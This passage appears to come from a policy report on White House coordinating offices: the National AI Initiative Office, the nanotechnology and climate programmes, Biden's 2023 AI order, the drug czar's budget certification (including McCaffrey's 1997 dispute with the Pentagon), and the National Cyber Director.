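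The Select Committee, an interagency body, does the planning. The OSTP director leads it with a co-chair from Commerce, the NSF or the Energy Department, who changes every year. The committee had to write a strategic plan within two years and update it at least every three years. It must propose a coordinated budget to OMB each year and report to Congress on spending within 90 days of the president's budget request. An agency's membership depends on an agreement between its head and the OSTP director, so the law doesn't force a reluctant agency to join.

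The third body, the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), consists of outsiders whom the Commerce secretary appoints from companies, universities and non-profit groups. They advise the president and the NAIIO on thirteen subjects, including whether safety gets enough attention in the initiative.

Safety appears elsewhere in the Act, but as a topic for research. The strategic plan must explain how agencies will support work on "ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias" and other issues. No provision lets the three bodies test an AI system, delay its release or stop another agency from using it. The Act is strictest about the intelligence agencies, which might object most strongly to interference. It forbids anyone in the initiative to "approve, interfere with, direct or to conduct" an intelligence activity, and it leaves the intelligence agencies' powers untouched. An intelligence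 agency would not need to argue against a safety proposal it disliked, because its operations are already beyond the initiative's legal reach. The initiative ends on 1 January 2031 unless Congress renews it.

### The NAIIO's record

OSTP opened the NAIIO in January 2021, days after the Act became law, and the White House announced that the office would be the "central hub" for federal AI coordination. Its first director was Lynne Parker, a computer scientist who served in OSTP under both Trump and Joe Biden, according to Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions*. She returned to university work in August 2022.

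The length of the gap after Parker is hard to determine. MeriTalk reported that Deirdre Mulligan, a law professor at Berkeley, succeeded her as a deputy chief technology officer and would be the "principal adviser" to the NAIIO. But NAIAC (2023), in its first annual report, said the director's post had been vacant since August 2022 and urged the president to fill it immediately. The archived White House site lists Mulligan as director, so she held the title at some point before Biden's term ended. The office seems to have had someone overseeing it during the gap, but no formal director for months.

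NAIAC also reported that for most of its existence the office had run on three full-time employees, all on loan from other agencies, and nine advisers in total. The committee warned that the NAIIO could not keep up its legal duties or coordinate the agencies with so few people, and asked for at least six permanent staff who knew both AI governance and how the executive branch works. Permanent staff would also have been better placed to press agencies for late answers, since a detailee may be pressing a future employer.

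Several of the Act's early deadlines slipped.

| Duty | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee's first report | 1 January 2022 | The committee did not exist until April 2022 and reported in mid-2023 |
| Strategic plan for AI | 1 January 2023 | OSTP published an updated research plan in May 2023 |
| First yearly report on AI spending | 90 days after the president's budget request of May 2021 | The report is dated December 2021 |

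The NAIIO was not responsible for all of these delays. The Commerce secretary appoints the advisory committee, and the agencies supply the spending figures. The strategic plan was the third in a series that began in 2016, so the agencies had an earlier plan to use while they waited. But a support office exists largely to keep such work on schedule, and nobody faced consequences when it ran late.

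Funding for the wider initiative also fell short. The Act authorised more than $1 billion in fiscal 2021 for work at the NSF, the Energy Department and two Commerce agencies. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later, and NAIAC reported that Congress had not provided the full amount. The NSF still set up 18 AI research institutes, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that writes technical standards, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Both agencies used their own staff and legal powers.

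NAIAC suggested stronger arrangements, including a Chief Responsible AI Officer, in OMB or the NAIIO, with authority to coordinate how agencies used AI. It also suggested an Emerging Technology Council, which the vice president might lead, so that technology disputes reached someone senior to the cabinet secretaries. Earlier proposals of that sort, in a Senate amendment and a House resolution, had failed. In January 2025, NAIAC (2025) drafted another set of recommendations, covering ten areas, for the new Trump administration. These included the familiar request to "fully staff and resource" the NAIIO, according to a summary by the law firm Akin, *NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues for the Trump Administration*.

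The office's present condition is hard to judge from outside. GAO's 2025 survey still listed it, but gave its legal duties rather than a count of its staff. OSTP officials declined to meet the auditors, although they sent written comments. The budget doesn't help either, because Congress normally pays for OSTP through a single account and does not set amounts for particular activities (House Science Committee, 2026). An OSTP director can therefore shrink the NAIIO to almost nothing without asking Congress.

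Nobody outside the White House appears to have evaluated how well the NAIIO worked. GAO described the office without assessing it, and OSTP has no inspector general of its own. NAIAC's 2023 report comes closest to an evaluation, but the committee advised the office and wanted it to grow.

The National AI Initiative Office appears to have lost its place as the hub. When the Trump administration asked the public for ideas for its AI action plan in early 2025, the small coordination office of the NITRD computing programme issued the request on behalf of OSTP. Sacks and two other White House advisers were in charge of the plan. The White House still uses the NSTC, for instance to bring agencies into the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to science.

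### Two older offices of the same type

The NAIIO's design was much like that of the earlier National Nanotechnology Initiative, which Clinton announced in 2000 to fund research on materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. An NSTC subcommittee coordinated the agencies, and the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office supported the subcommittee. A 2003 law gave the initiative a statutory basis and required regular outside reviews. The agencies shared the coordination office's costs of roughly $3 million a year and spent well over $1 billion a year on their own nanotechnology research.

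The initiative lasted through several changes of president, and its coordination office was useful for publishing plans, running workshops and reporting on spending. The office did less well on safety. Some scientists feared that tiny engineered particles might harm workers or the environment, and agencies reported spending about $38 million on such risks in fiscal 2006. GAO reviewed the 119 projects reported and found in 2008 that 22 were not mainly about risk. It attributed this to poor guidance for agencies on classifying projects. The coordinators had added up the agencies' figures without anyone checking the classifications.

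Later that year a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the initiative's plan for safety research. The panel found no clear goals, no plan for reaching them and no means of reviewing the research that agencies funded. Spending on research into the risks grew in the meantime, and the initiative produced a new safety strategy in 2011. This was a modest success for a small office and its outside critics. But the strategy dealt with research, and only regulators such as the EPA could restrict a product, under their own laws.

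The US Global Change Research Program had a stronger law behind it. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 required the agencies that study climate and other global changes to plan their work together. It also required a scientific assessment for the president and Congress at least every four years. The first National Climate Assessment came out in 2000, so the next was due in 2004. George W. Bush's administration planned a series of shorter reports instead, and GAO found in 2005 that these would not meet the deadline.

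Environmental groups sued, and in August 2007 a federal judge in California ruled that the government had broken the law and ordered it to produce an assessment by the end of May 2008. The government did so two days early. No member of the interagency committee could have forced that result. The groups won because the statute required a specific document by a specific date, which the judge could enforce.

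The programme was much easier to damage in 2025. Its small office relied on staff from a consulting firm, ICF, whose contract NASA managed for the other agencies. In April NASA cancelled the contract. Agencies took back the employees they had lent, and later that month the administration dismissed the nearly 400 volunteers who were writing the sixth assessment. By early July the programme's website, which held the earlier assessments, was offline.

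Congress had not repealed the 1990 Act, which still required the government to publish an assessment. But the fifth assessment had appeared in November 2023, so the next was not due until late 2027, and a lawsuit over a missed deadline, like the one in 2007, would probably have to wait until then. The Act also gave the report much more protection than it gave the people who wrote it. An administration can keep a committee from working by canceling a contract and recalling a few detailees, without a vote in Congress or a public argument about climate science.

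### The 2023 AI order and the White House AI Council

Biden tried to strengthen coordination with his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order took its tasks out of the usual committee process and gave most of them a responsible official and a deadline. Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracked the order, counted 150 requirements in *By the Numbers*, while GAO, counting differently, found over 100. A new White House AI Council, led by the president's deputy chief of staff for policy, brought together cabinet secretaries and other agency heads to see that the work was done on time.

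Like the NSTC, the council could not order a department to act. Its advantage was that the president had already signed the instruction, so a secretary who missed a deadline was late on a direct presidential assignment. The council's chair also worked near the Oval Office.

OMB's guidance on how agencies should use AI shows the difference most clearly. A December 2020 law required OMB to write it within 270 days, by September 2021. In December 2023 GAO reported that OMB had still not issued it and that agencies could not finish their own plans without it. Biden's order gave OMB 150 days, and OMB published the guidance on the last day, 28 March 2024. OMB had the same task as before, and the main change was that a White House council was now monitoring its work.

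In January 2024 the administration reported that it had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to make developers of the most powerful AI systems report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. NIST published guidance on the risks of generative AI in July. In October the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than 100 actions due in the order's first year.

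That figure was the administration's assessment of its own work. Stanford's tracker was meant to be stricter. It marked a task "implemented" only if there was enough public evidence apart from the White House's own fact sheet, and "not verifiably implemented" where such evidence was missing. Some tasks were classified or internal, so a lack of public proof did not mean that an agency had failed. Many tasks were reports, plans and guidance that the responsible agencies had little reason to resist. The record shows that named owners and short deadlines overcame delay, but it is weaker evidence of what would have happened if, for example, the Defense Department had refused to carry out a safety check.

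Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the council ended with it. Three days later he signed another order directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's and to suspend, revise or rescind what conflicted with his own policy. The reporting duty for AI developers was the part of Biden's order that most resembled a binding safety requirement. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports regular but had not finished it, and without the order behind it the proposal went no further. A finished regulation could also have been repealed, but withdrawing one normally requires an agency to give public notice, take comments and defend its reasons in court.

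Trump's January order called for changes to OMB's guidance, and in April 2025 OMB replaced both of Biden's main memos on federal AI, one on use and a later one on buying. A 2020 law still required OMB to give agencies guidance, so it could not withdraw the old memos without replacing them. The new memos kept the agencies' chief AI officers and the council for them, which OMB leads. Agencies also still had to publish lists of the ways they use AI, because a separate law passed in December 2022 required it.

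Agencies did not always carry out their legal duties well. In December 2023, after finding gaps and errors in several of those lists, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies for meeting their AI requirements. By July 2025, agencies had carried out four of the recommendations.

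## The drug czar and the power to review other agencies' budgets

The NSTC's committees cannot tell their members what to spend, and many people who have held or studied coordinating jobs think coordinators fail because they lack that power. The drug czar, who directs the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) in the Executive Office of the President, is the best test of that view. Congress gave the director more formal power over other agencies' money than almost any other coordinator has had.

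### The argument that coordinators need a budget

The argument for giving coordinators budget power is that agencies do what they have money to do. A coordinator usually controls none of that money, so an agency that dislikes a request can ignore it. On this view, coordinators fail because they lack budget power, and Congress could solve the problem by giving them some. Ridge made the same argument when he complained about coordinating without a checkbook. Barry McCaffrey, a retired Army general who was Bill Clinton's drug czar from 1996 to 2001, credited it to Colin Powell. In a briefing transcript from the White House (1997), he recalled Powell's advice as "don't tell me about your policies, tell me about your budget".

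Wilson's examples include agencies that turned money down to protect their independence, which weakens the first step of the argument. Koskinen controlled no agency's budget, and he told Fox News that the key was to recruit cabinet secretaries as partners instead of giving them orders. But he had OMB's backing, so his success doesn't refute the argument.

"Power over a budget" can mean the right to review an agency's request and declare it too small, or the right to decide how much the agency gets. Congress gave the drug czar the right to review requests but left the decision to OMB, the president and itself.

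### What the law gives the drug czar

The Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1988 created the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) to write a national drug control strategy, combine the budget requests of all the agencies involved into one drug budget, and oversee their work. The U.S. Code section *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors* now gives the director the same rank as cabinet secretaries and bars the director from holding any other federal post at the same time.

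The office's best-known power is budget certification, in which the director formally determines whether an agency's budget request is adequate for the national drug strategy. The law also gives the office several other powers, each with a limit.

| Power | Limit |
|---|---|
| Certify or "decertify" an agency's budget request | OMB can still change the request |
| Approve or block an agency's plan to shift money that Congress has already appropriated, above $5 million or 10 per cent of a programme | Silence for 30 days counts as approval, and the agency head can appeal to the president |
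| Move drug money from one agency to another | Every agency head affected must agree, and no agency can lose more than 3 per cent of its drug money |
| Issue a "fund control notice", which directs when and on which activities an agency spends its drug money | The notice cannot contradict a specific appropriation or statute |
| Have agencies lend drug control staff to one another or to ONDCP | At most 50 people a year from the Defense Department and 10 from any other |

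Of the director's powers, the fund control notice comes closest to directive authority. Officials may not spend money in violation of a notice, but the law leaves discipline to the head of their own agency, who may have approved the spending. Agency heads must also comply with the director's requests to lend staff, but only for small numbers of people.

The drug czar's budget powers do not cover intelligence programmes, and neither do those in the National AI Initiative Act. The president can bring an intelligence programme under the czar's review, and so can the czar jointly with the responsible intelligence and defence officials.

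ONDCP also has its own money. Its High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas (HIDTA) grants help federal, state, local and tribal police work together in places with heavy drug traffic. The 1998 law renewing the office permanently authorised these grants, according to the White House's *Information & Resources*. Another programme pays for community coalitions that try to keep young people off drugs. The grants give the office partners outside Washington, but they are too small to change what a large department does. For fiscal 1999 the president requested $449 million for ONDCP, including money for a national advertising campaign, out of a drug budget of $17.1 billion.

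### Certification, step by step

Certification begins months before an agency's request reaches OMB. ONDCP's *Budget Formulation* (2021), a set of instructions to agencies, follows the law as Congress revised it in 2018.

1. By 1 July the director sends agencies funding recommendations for the coming budget and the four years after it.
2. In the summer each bureau, such as the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) within the Justice Department, sends its proposal to ONDCP at the same time as it sends it to its own department.
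3. The director replies in writing. If the proposal is inadequate, the reply lists the funding levels and initiatives that would make it adequate.
4. The agency head must put those levels and initiatives into the request that goes to OMB. An impact statement explains what the change would do to the agency's other work.
5. In the autumn the agency sends its request to OMB and a copy to ONDCP. The director then certifies or decertifies it and reports the finding to Congress.
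6. OMB sends back its decisions, a stage that budget officials call "passback". ONDCP, like the agencies, can appeal to OMB and then to the president.

The law sets no penalty for an agency head who disregards step 4 and leaves the money out, and it doesn't stop OMB from removing the money a few weeks later. Decertification doesn't block a request or take any funds away. The OMB director must even agree to the form on which agencies send their drug requests to ONDCP.

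The director cannot confirm a budget request that is too low to achieve the strategy's goals, but the law has no matching finding for a request that is too high or funds the wrong thing. A safety coordinator with the same power could call for more inspectors but could not use certification to hold back money for the dangerous work they inspect.

Whether a budget request is "adequate" is a matter of judgement. ONDCP's internal memos in the late 1990s described certification as the collective opinion of its analysts and managers and said it was not meant as a technical analysis, according to GAO's *ONDCP Efforts to Manage the National Drug Control Budget* (1999). The analysts considered whether a request matched the strategy, covered the office's chosen initiatives and followed overall budget trends. Relying on judgement leaves room to negotiate and lets an agency answer that the drug czar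 has a different opinion.

### McCaffrey and the Pentagon

In August 1997 McCaffrey asked the Defense Department to fund two initiatives, one in the Andes and one in Mexico, in its fiscal 1999 budget request. The department answered that Congress had not yet passed the necessary laws. In September it sent him a draft that set aside $809 million for counterdrug work. McCaffrey called the programme underfunded and asked for $141 million more. He then met William Cohen, the secretary of defence, and Cohen's deputy, but they did not reach an agreement.

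On 6 November McCaffrey told Cohen in a letter that he would not certify the budget. Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997) reported that this was the first time a drug czar had used the power against an agency. McCaffrey also gave the letter to The Washington Post and told the paper that the Pentagon had ignored "a modest ding". An anonymous ONDCP official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon’s Effort in Fight* that the aim was to show that the director was serious about his job.

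The Pentagon objected partly on practical grounds. Its spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, said that officials in the Andes could not usefully spend twice as much, that the National Guard's programme was already adequate, and that intercepting traffickers in the Caribbean was a job for customs officers and the Coast Guard. The department also expected flat budgets for years, so more drug money would have to come from other military programmes. Cohen called the sums excessive. Pentagon officials hoped the White House would overrule McCaffrey, even though by law department heads "shall comply" with his recommendations.

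The White House treated the refusal as a starting point for negotiation. Its spokesman, Mike McCurry, said OMB's review would resolve both sides' concerns quietly, "not in The Washington Post". McCaffrey appealed to OMB for the full $141 million. In mid-December the Pentagon announced it would support more counterdrug spending, and late that month it agreed with OMB on a total of $883 million, which Clinton approved and sent to Congress. That was about $75 million above the draft, slightly more than half of the increase McCaffrey had asked for. The Pentagon also agreed to move $15 million of expected savings to the National Guard's counterdrug work.

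Two documents from the time confirm the sums. The Los Angeles Times listed McCaffrey's four demands the day after his letter, and ONDCP's budget volume, *The National Drug Control Strategy, 1998*, published in February 1998, itemised the increases.

| Programme | McCaffrey's demand | Increase in the president's request |
|---|---|---|
| Andean region | $75 million | $60.8 million |
| National Guard | $30 million | $15 million |
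| Mexico | $24 million | $4 million |
| Caribbean | $12 million | $8.5 million |

According to the budget volume, the Pentagon's counterdrug budget for the previous year was $847.7 million, so its draft of $809 million was a cut of nearly $39 million. About half of McCaffrey's $75 million increase only reversed that cut, and the final request was about 4 per cent above the previous year's budget.

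Still, McCaffrey moved the Pentagon, a far larger department that had refused him for three months. It's hard to say how much the certification power itself contributed. Pentagon officials told GAO that they kept revising their budget until late December, and their covering letter in September had said that more counterdrug money might follow. McCaffrey's appeal to OMB and his publicity may have done as much as the formal finding. OMB and the president decided the sum, and a compromise was possible because money can be divided. It is harder to compromise on a rule, such as one requiring inspectors to see a crate before it leaves a laboratory.

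### The refusals that didn't happen

ONDCP did not refuse certification to three of the other agencies that GAO studied in the same budget round. In August it asked the Justice Department to put more into four DEA initiatives but named no sums. The DEA's autumn request was about $82 million below its summer one, but ONDCP certified it because it judged that the core programmes still had enough money. The Customs Service's request fell by $71 million between summer and autumn after its parent department, the Treasury, made cuts. ONDCP certified that request too, then appealed to OMB for $160 million more for Customs. OMB cut Customs' total further, though it added $29 million for security at ports and borders.

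The threat to refuse certification worked better on the health department. McCaffrey wanted the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration to expand drug treatment through its grants to the states. The department preferred to stop paying for services directly and base its programmes on research, and its September request left out the changes he wanted. In October ONDCP drafted a letter decertifying the request and seeking at least $450 million more. After two meetings the department sent OMB an amended request with about $192 million in extra drug money, which agency officials told GAO was unusual. ONDCP certified it a week later. OMB kept the additional treatment money but cut the agency's other prevention and treatment funds by $75.6 million.

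GAO concluded that certification had raised the president's proposed drug budget for only one of the four agencies, the Pentagon. In December ONDCP asked OMB for $719 million across five initiatives, and the president's final decisions included $100 million for drug agencies, to be divided according to ONDCP's recommendations. Customs received $25 million of it for detection equipment. This small fund gave McCaffrey something closer to direct control over spending than certification did, though the president decided whether to provide it.

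The 1997 refusal may also have been the last. Adams (2007), a budget scholar who oversaw national security spending at OMB earlier in the Clinton years, wrote that to his knowledge a drug czar had decertified an agency's budget only once. He thought the resulting quarrel was so bitter that nobody used the power again. His count relies on memory and stops in 2007, and nobody appears to have published a fuller one. The 2021 instructions still include decertification, so the power formally exists.

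Refusals may be rare because agencies give way first, as the health department partly did, or because drug czars have learned to certify whatever they receive. The 1997 round contains examples of both. That autumn, ONDCP certified the State Department's budget without a complete request, but called it only "minimally" adequate because it neglected Mexico and the Caribbean. Adams leaned towards the second explanation. He thought agencies followed their own drug strategies and ONDCP mostly added them together.

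### Missing strategies and lapsed laws

ONDCP needs a national strategy to measure agencies' drug budgets against before it can certify them. GAO's *The Office of National Drug Control Policy Should Develop Key Planning Elements* (2019) found that the office issued no strategy in 2017 or 2018, although the law required one. It therefore could not certify budgets as the law prescribed. Federal agencies received $33 billion for drug control in fiscal 2018.

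The office issued a 23-page strategy in January 2019, but GAO found that it met only some of the requirements GAO checked and lacked, for instance, the required five-year projection of budget priorities. Congress had added new duties in October 2018, including a plan for expanding treatment, and ONDCP could not show GAO how it would meet them by the next deadline in February 2020. The office accepted two of GAO's four recommendations. It disputed the other two, which concerned a public database of drug statistics, because it considered the database good enough. GAO added the national effort against drug misuse to its list of high-risk federal programmes in 2021. In December 2022, GAO reported that the latest strategy met some legal requirements but that the office still needed a process for meeting the rest.

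The drug czar's office, which judges whether other agencies' plans are adequate, has repeatedly produced inadequate plans itself. No court or rival agency made it produce its missing strategies, whereas environmental groups forced the release of the overdue climate assessment in 2008.

Congress has also been careless about the office's legal basis. The 1988 law and its 1994 renewal had expired on 30 September 1997, about five weeks before McCaffrey's refusal, and the office was operating on a yearly funding act signed in October. The next law, passed in 1998, ran until 2003, and another, from 2006, ran until 2010. The office kept receiving money after that (Congressional Research Service, 2013), but Congress did not renew its authority until 2018. Agencies kept sending in their budgets during these gaps, so a funding act can keep a coordinator going for years without a current authorisation.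 But relying on funding acts also meant that Congress could have closed the office by leaving one line out of a spending bill.

The office's staffing has been less stable than its powers. In 2000 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers reviewed the office under a contract with GAO, which published the findings as *PricewaterhouseCoopers' Review of the Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2000). The review was favourable about the office's dealings with other agencies, where it had clear goals and tracked results. Internally, however, authority and much of the office's knowledge were concentrated in McCaffrey, turnover was high, and up to 38 per cent of senior and professional posts were at risk of falling vacant that year, when a presidential election was due. The reviewers found almost no written guidance for successors. According to the Congressional Research Service, the operating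 budget and staff numbers both fell every year from fiscal 2010 to 2018, when the operating budget was about $18 million.

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed taking away most of the office's own budget. ONDCP (2025) requested $21.8 million and 72 full-time-equivalent staff for fiscal 2026, and proposed moving the trafficking-area grants to the Justice Department and other grants to the health department. Congress left the grants with the office, whose total for 2026 was $463.6 million. In its next budget request, ONDCP (2026) proposed the same amount and the same transfers.

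The Congressional Research Service had already considered the idea in 2018, asking whether local police would still see the programme as a shared effort if the DEA ran it, and how losing the grants would affect ONDCP's wider role. Certification does not depend on the grants, so the drug czar would keep the power to review billions of dollars in other agencies' budget requests, but would have almost nothing to offer a police chief or a federal department in exchange for cooperation.

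### Why overdose deaths are a poor measure

Critics of the drug czar often point to the drug problem itself. Stephen Hess, a presidential scholar at the Brookings Institution, asked Fox News in 2009 whether anyone had noticed "major coordination, improvement and better programs" because of the office. His question combines how well agencies work together with how many people drugs harm, and either can change without the other.

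Almost 70,000 Americans died of overdoses in 2018, 27 per cent more than in 2015. The increase covers the two years without a strategy, but its main cause was opioids, especially fentanyl, which is far stronger than heroin and which traffickers had begun to sell widely before 2017. A well-run office might have reacted sooner, but the death toll doesn't show how much sooner or how many lives that would have saved. It is just as hard to tell whether the office contributed to the recent fall in deaths. Provisional figures put deaths at about 110,000 in 2023 and about 80,000 in 2024, and researchers disagree about how much of the drop came from treatment, wider use of the overdose antidote naloxone or changes in the drugs on sale.

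Drug deaths also reflect the strategy as much as the coordination. If every agency had carried out a bad strategy perfectly, people would have kept dying even though the coordinator had succeeded. A fairer test is whether the strategy comes out on time, whether agencies change their budget requests after a review, and whether OMB keeps those changes, since the office has more influence over these. GAO could apply this test to the 1999 budget because it had the letters and successive drafts. McCaffrey's office was then building a system to measure the results of drug programmes, but GAO doubted that enough data existed and could not see how the system would inform budget decisions.

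### What budget review buys

ONDCP's history doesn't support the claim that coordinators fail only because they lack budget power. The office has had a form of that power since 1988, and agencies have still sent in requests it thought too small. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that ONDCP cannot decide any agency's budget, but this changes the claim to say that only the people who decide budgets can make agencies cooperate. Adams drew roughly this conclusion, and wanted a planning process, fixed in law, in which OMB and the National Security Council, the White House body for foreign and defence policy, would set priorities across agencies and tie them to the budget.

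Budget review let McCaffrey put his case to cabinet secretaries before their requests were final, and to OMB afterwards. A czar without that power would have had to ask for those meetings as a favour. Review also creates a written record. Under the 2018 law, the director must keep each written finding that a request is inadequate, and must send Congress the certification or decertification with a copy of what the agency should have asked for. The agency head must send Congress the impact statement. Members of Congress can then see that a department asked for too little and add the money themselves. In 1998 Congress gave all four agencies GAO studied more than the president had requested, but certification probably had little to do with it, because emergency money accounted for the increase in the drug budget as a whole.

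Budget review would help a safety requirement most when an agency tries to underfund the checks. If the health agency in the earlier example proposed to halve its team of inspectors, a coordinator with ONDCP's powers could find the request inadequate, and the health secretary would have to restore the inspectors before sending the request to OMB. OMB could still cut them, but Congress would have a record of the coordinator's finding. Budget review would do much less about the Army's crate, because the Army wants to ship on Monday and the review happens once a year, for money that agencies will spend a year or more later.

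## The National Cyber Director: a coordinator created by law

The defence law that set up the National AI Initiative Office in January 2021 also created the National Cyber Director. The director runs the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates how federal agencies protect computer networks. Like the drug czar, the director needs Senate confirmation and reviews other agencies' budget proposals. Unlike the drug czar, the director cannot certify those proposals or refuse to. ONCD's record therefore shows fairly clearly what a coordinator with little power over money gains from being created by law.

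A law can keep a president from abolishing a post, let the office hire its own staff, require reports to Congress, and give the Senate a vote on each new director. Congress had a recent reason to want these protections, since the White House had ended an earlier cybersecurity post by email.

### The post that ended with an email

Before 2018, a cybersecurity coordinator on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC) coordinated agencies' cyber work and helped manage the Pentagon's cyber operations. News reports disagree about who created the post. The trade publication CyberScoop credited George W. Bush, while the Reuters story *Trump scraps cyber czar post after first appointee leaves*, published in Lincoln Daily News, credited Barack Obama. Each account is partly right, because Bush had a special adviser on cyberspace security and Obama created the coordinator's title in 2009.

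Rob Joyce, who came from the National Security Agency, was Donald Trump's first coordinator. He left in May 2018 after 14 months, while John Bolton, the new national security adviser, was reorganising the NSC staff. The homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, had already left, according to Axios' *White House eliminates cyber coordinator post* (2018). A few days after Joyce left, Bolton's aide Christine Samuelian emailed the staff that the coordinator's role would end.

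In her email, quoted in The Week's *The White House has officially eliminated its top cybersecurity policy position*, she said that removing a layer of bureaucracy would bring greater "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch". The phrase comes from Alexander Hamilton, who used it to argue for having one president instead of a governing council. Bolton was doing nearly the opposite by replacing one coordinator with two senior directors. NSC spokesman Robert Palladino said the two could coordinate because they sat near each other. CBS News' *White House cybersecurity coordinator position eliminated* reported that he also told reporters the change would increase accountability.

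Rosenzweig and Reiss (2018), in *Bolton’s Magnificent Idea*, had mocked the plan a few days earlier by pretending to agree that federal agencies had no need to coordinate on cybersecurity. The R Street Institute's *White House dumps ‘cyber czar’ advisory position* was equally sarcastic about agencies managing without a single person in charge. Both were predictions, made before there was any damage to cite. But it was already clear that the post had little protection, since Bolton could eliminate it without a vote, a public notice or a reason that would satisfy a court.

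### What the Solarium Commission proposed

Three months later Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to work out a strategy for defending the country against serious cyberattacks. It took its name from Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 planning exercise. Its fourteen commissioners included members of Congress, administration officials and people from private industry. Senator Angus King, an independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, led it.

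The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Final Report* (2020) recommended bringing back a cyber director at the White House. This was one of more than 75 recommendations in the 182-page report, according to Fortune (2020).

The proposed post closely resembled the one Bolton had abolished. The only significant difference, according to Duo, a security company that runs a news site, was that the Senate would confirm the director. The commission wanted the director to coordinate the government's cyber units and did not recommend merging them into one agency. It also wanted more power for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian networks. CISA's head would serve five-year terms to allow time for long-range planning.

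MeriTalk reported that Frank Cilluffo, one of the commissioners, compared the director to a head coach who drives the plans of the offensive and defensive coordinators. The director would also be able to convene the Cabinet or the NSC. The coaching comparison overstated the director's power, since a head coach can bench a player who ignores the plan and the director has no equivalent authority over agencies.

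Gallagher acknowledged that the commissioners had debated whether the Senate should confirm the director. Confirmation lets Congress question a candidate, but a president may trust an adviser less if that adviser also answers to Congress. The idea still had broad support. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Cybersecurity* put a Senate-confirmed director first among its top five recommendations to the government. Security Magazine listed three Democrats and three Republicans among the sponsors of the House bill.

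Commissioners argued for the bill in Congress that summer. Langevin, Gallagher and Spaulding (2020) presented the case to a House committee in *U.S. Cybersecurity Preparedness and H.R. 7331, the National Cyber Director Act*. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, was a witness in *Review of the Recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (King, Gallagher and Inglis, 2020) and became the first National Cyber Director a year later.

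### What the law gave the director

Under the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director*, the director is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy and leads coordination of the strategy's implementation. The director also prepares plans, subject to the president's approval, for responding to major cyberattacks, and reports to Congress every year on cyber threats and on how well agencies are carrying out the strategy. Besides ordinary civil servants, the office can hire up to 75 people outside the usual federal rules on employment and pay. Agencies can lend it staff for up to three years.

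The cyber director has less power over agency budgets than the drug czar. The director reviews agencies' budget proposals but can only advise agency heads on whether the proposals fit the national strategy. An agency head who disagrees can send the proposal to OMB unchanged, and the law doesn't require anyone to tell Congress.

The law also denies the director the power to give departments orders. It leaves every department head's authority unchanged and forbids the director to direct or interfere with military operations, intelligence activities, diplomatic work, or criminal and national security investigations. These are the activities most likely to conflict with a security requirement. For example, if an intelligence agency wanted to keep secret a software flaw that it uses for spying, and the agencies defending civilian networks wanted the flaw repaired, the director could argue for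 the repair but could not order it.

Lawfare's 2021 legal analysis *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight of the National Cyber Director* concluded that the director had no significant legal authority independent of the president. Apart from the power to hire staff, the law gave the director only advisory and coordinating duties, like those of any White House aide. The president did not have to nominate anyone when the post fell vacant, and could ignore the director or take advice on cybersecurity from somebody else. The director has no fixed term and serves at the president's pleasure.

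Lawfare found one legal advantage in Senate confirmation. A federal statute lets the president delegate presidential powers to the heads of agencies and to Senate-confirmed officials, which excludes most White House aides. A president could therefore let the cyber director approve attack response plans without sending them to the Oval Office. But the president can take back a delegated power, so the director would still depend on the president's support, as an ordinary czar does.

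Senate confirmation did less to open the Office of the National Cyber Director to scrutiny than its supporters might have expected. Lawfare argued that because the director had no independent authority, the office was exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and Congress faced extra constitutional limits when investigating it. The office moved some way towards openness in March 2026, when its *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* proposed rules for how it would carry out the information act.

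### Directors, vacancies and the NSC

Joe Biden did not nominate a director until April 2021. By then he had appointed Anne Neuberger to a new NSC post, deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. His nominee for director, Chris Inglis, took office that July, but Congress did not give ONCD its first appropriation until November.

The law had created the director without removing the NSC's cyber staff, so the White House again had two centres for cyber policy. Neuberger's team worked mainly on foreign threats and responses to them, and Inglis's on defending networks at home. Their work overlapped on rules for critical industries and on major attacks, and reporters described a rivalry, which officials played down. The law gave Inglis little leverage in such disputes, because it required him to offer the NSC staff advice "for their consideration". Biden's May 2021 order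 on cybersecurity had also put off defining the director's role until the office was running.

| Period | Head of ONCD |
|---|---|
| January to July 2021 | Nobody |
| July 2021 to February 2023 | Chris Inglis |
| February to December 2023 | Acting directors, chiefly Kemba Walden |
| December 2023 to January 2025 | Harry Coker |
| January to August 2025 | No confirmed director |
| August 2025 to November 2026 | Sean Cairncross |
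| From November 2026 | Kirsten Davies, acting |

ONCD had no confirmed director for about 22 of its first 60 months. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), a status report on the national cybersecurity strategy, listed the continuing vacancy as a challenge to carrying out the strategy. The Senate caused some of the delay, but Biden also waited until July 2023 to name a successor to Inglis. Lawfare had pointed out that the law did not require him to name anyone.

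The office kept working through the 2023 gap. The administration published its National Cybersecurity Strategy two weeks after Inglis left, and ONCD issued the implementation plan that July under Walden. ONCD benefited from being created by law, with its own staff and appropriation, whereas Joyce's post had lasted only a few days after he left.

### A strategy with owners and dates

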